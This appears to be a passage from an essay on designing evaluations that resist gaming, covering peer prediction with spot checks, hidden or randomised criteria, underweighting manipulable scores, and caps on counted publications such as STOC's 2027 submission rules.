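| Checked, scored against the expert | $30 | $0 |

If the organiser checks a share p of the papers, reading leaves both raters better off than judging by length when

30p + 18(1 − p) − 6 > 50(1 − p),

which requires checking more than 61% of papers. Even then, judging by length remains an equilibrium, because a rater who starts reading alone stops matching the other one. Removing that equilibrium takes checks on more than 70%.

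If the organiser instead ignores the other rater and pays a flat fee for every unchecked paper, reading is worthwhile when 30p > 6, so checking just over 20% of papers is enough. Reading is then the best choice whatever the other rater does. If the organiser also divides the payments on checked papers by p, as in the earlier calculation, flat fees work at any rate of checking. The combined scheme still needs a rate above 25% before both raters are better off reading.

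Suppose a feature that takes little effort to judge follows the same statistical pattern as raters' considered opinions. A payment rule that uses only the reports, and was written without knowledge of the pattern, must pay the same for either. Reporting the feature takes less effort, so every rater prefers to do that. Gao and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, adding any of the peer prediction methods they examined never reduces the share of items the organiser has to check. Their proof assumes that raters are indifferent to risk and that the organiser doesn't mind how much the scheme pays out, which is reasonable when the payment is a grade or a badge but less so when it is money.

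Defenders of peer prediction can reply that the result concerns which equilibrium gives the highest reward, and people may not find that one. Strangers who each rate a few papers have no obvious way to agree to rate by length instead of, say, the number of equations, whereas answering the question asked is a natural convention. But students in the same class, or reviewers in a small field, can talk to each other. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one, the Halloween game, in which they colluded.

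A stronger reply is to change the design by arranging students in layers, as Luca de Alfaro and colleagues independently proposed in 2015. Staff check the top layer, and each student below is scored against someone in the layer above. A second-layer student who knows that their reference has read the essay gains nothing by grading it on length, so honesty is the only equilibrium. If each student served as the reference for five others, ten students in the top layer could support 50 in the second and 250 in the third. Peer reports thus extend the effect of a few staff checks to many students, which flat fees can't do. But as Gao and colleagues note, the design works only if all the students know which layer they are in. It also depends on each layer trusting the one above, so doubts about a few students near the top could spread to everyone scored against them.

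Gao and colleagues report that an earlier version of the flat-fee scheme worked well over three years in a large class, though they were assessing their own design.

### Hiding or varying the criteria

Spot checks need someone who can establish the truth, or at least judge it more reliably than the people being scored. Without such a person, the organiser has to make the proxy harder to game. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to do this and the drawbacks of each.

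Keeping a criterion secret stops people from aiming at it. A funder might announce that it wants reliable research without revealing that it will look for shared data. This works only if applicants understand the goal well enough to pursue it, since otherwise the rewards look arbitrary. Criteria also become harder to keep secret over time, because people can infer them from who wins, and staff whose own performance depends on the results have a reason to drop hints. Secrecy therefore suits criteria that are used only once, like exam questions that change every year.

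Hiding the scoring criteria may not prevent gaming if people can guess them well enough. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 how simulated applicants should divide their effort to improve their scores, without giving the models the exact scoring formula. In most of the five settings, applicants who followed the advice gained as much as those who followed a standard theoretical model of strategic behaviour, although the advice sometimes required more effort than the gain justified.

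Randomisation makes gaming less profitable even when everyone knows the possible criteria. Suppose a prize committee could use any of four criteria, a high mark is worth $10, and an author can fake a high mark on one criterion for $5. Faking pays if the author knows which criterion will count. If the committee draws one at random after the work is done, a fake still costs $5 but earns only $2.50 on average. A real improvement would raise the paper's mark on whichever criterion was drawn. However, some deserving people will lose by chance, and many will think that unfair. Random weights also won't match the importance of each criterion. But an organiser who randomly assigns different criteria to different groups can later compare their work and learn which criteria helped.

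Using several measures protects parts of the goal that a single measure leaves out. Manheim gives the example of judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic, which gives science and art no weight. Several measures can also be harder to manipulate than one. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, manipulation inflates a score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for a single measure and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for four equally weighted measures, so the inflation falls by three quarters.

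That calculation assumes people have to manipulate each measure separately. Italy's promotion rule used three measures, but a single new paper full of self-citations could raise the author's publication count, citation count and h-index together. Each extra measure also needs its own protection against gaming, and a long list makes it harder for people to see what they should achieve.

An organiser can also set some of the criteria afterwards, for example by discarding a measure that people seem to have gamed. If everyone knows this may happen, they have less reason to game any measure. But setting criteria late delays feedback and gives power to whoever makes the choice, who could favour friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the score open, such as the weights, and giving the decision to somebody who isn't directly involved. Committing in advance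 to draw the final weights at random would remove the suspicion of favouritism, but not the delay.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

The regression formula from the discussion of Goodhart's law shows how far to trust a noisy score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that when people can manipulate the score, the scorer should give it even less weight than its measured accuracy justifies.

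In a simple version of their model, each person has a quality Q and a gaming ability G. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and they are unrelated. The scorer estimates quality by multiplying a person's score by a weight β. A higher weight makes gaming more rewarding, so the score is

Q + βG.

The estimate is then βQ + β²G, and its expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real quality less than full weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

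| Weight | Why a scorer might choose it | Error from underweighting | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is best if nobody games | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 | It is best given the gaming it causes | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It gives the lowest total error | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0 | The scorer ignores the score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A scorer who sets the weight at 1 because past scores were accurate does no better than one who ignores the scores. Once gaming starts, the scorer might collect new data, estimate a lower weight, watch behaviour change and estimate again. This process settles at 0.68, where the weight in use equals the weight estimated from the latest data.

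Yet 0.59 is better, because moving below 0.68 reduces gaming, which improves the information itself. A slight move barely affects how well the scorer uses the existing information, since 0.68 is the best use of it.

The scorer has to commit to the lower weight. When people respond to a weight of 0.59, their scores become accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and switching to it after the scores are in would cut the error to 0.26. But if people expect the switch, they will game more, and the weight will end up back at 0.68. A published rule that is hard to change can therefore be more accurate than a committee that picks the best weight for each year's figures.

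Frankel and Kartik describe related work by Ian Ball, who extended the model to several measures. Ball found that, under certain conditions, the scorer should give every measure less weight than repeated re-estimation would. They also mention a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight that supported a similar method of allowing for manipulation.

Commitment reduces the remaining error in this example by a modest amount, about 9%. This gain depends on people differing in how much they game. If everyone inflated their score by the same amount, the scorer could subtract it. The advice can also reverse if the scorer values the ability to game. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses.

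Competition between scorers makes commitment harder. A university that pays less attention to publication counts gives up some information, but candidates will keep writing extra papers for the other universities. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing scorers to end up at the equivalent of 0.68, and suggest that a government could intervene to improve on this. Scorers could also act together.

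### Limits on how many works count

A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed joint action of this kind in hiring. AI has made papers much easier to produce, so a long publication list is weaker evidence of ability. The group asks departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. It also asks them to test how well candidates understand these works, for instance through a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends the guidelines and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality ahead of quantity.

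Similar limits already exist in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that the main German and Dutch research funders judge applicants' records on a few attached publications, the European Research Council considers up to ten, and some hiring committees ask for three. Huiberts argues that papers beyond the third then stop mattering to a young researcher's career. This is a supporter's personal account, with no data on whether research improved.

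A cap of three papers makes it less useful to split results into thin papers. Someone with four results can show a committee all four by combining them in one paper, but only three by publishing them separately. The cap still rewards quantity, though, unless the committee can tell when a high rating is due to luck. If the ratings of a person's papers differ only by luck, the best three out of ten will average about 1.07 standard deviations above that person's mean, and the best three out of thirty about 1.67.

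The committee also has to read the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates uploaded a single paper with their applications, and Fortnow wasn't sure that anyone always read it. Questioning candidates about their work is harder to skip, and it works a little like a spot check because they don't know which questions will come up. However, it tests whether candidates understand the work rather than whether the work is good.

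STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has applied limits at an earlier stage. Under its 2027 call for papers, each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. The video instructions allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but an author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC says it introduced the rules because it expected more submissions than its committee could properly discuss, expected many more of them to be mediocre, and feared that authors who had generated papers with AI would be unable to answer basic questions about them.

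Other fields have chosen much looser caps. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author. For 2027 it also limited each author to one paper on which none of the co-authors has the publication record required of reviewers.

The STOC rules have drawbacks. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) points out that the cap could hurt students whose advisers work on many papers, and that reviewers might judge non-native English speakers by their videos. A prolific author could also avoid the cap by leaving their name off some papers. STOC has also ended anonymous submission, partly so that authors stand behind their work. This allows famous names to influence reviewers again, and a famous name made a large difference in the experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper.

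There is little evidence yet that any of this works. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list for 2027 has included 1,665 papers, though reviewers may consider fewer because STOC treats papers without a video as withdrawn.

A doubling of submissions doesn't show that the cap failed, since there might have been even more without it. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in their latest rounds. But a cap of five was unlikely to limit the total by itself, because 800 people submitting five papers each could still produce 4,000. It mainly stops a few authors from submitting dozens. STOC calls the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. Submission counts will be easy to compare with earlier years, but it will be harder to tell whether the accepted papers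 are better, because the same rules change what reviewers see.
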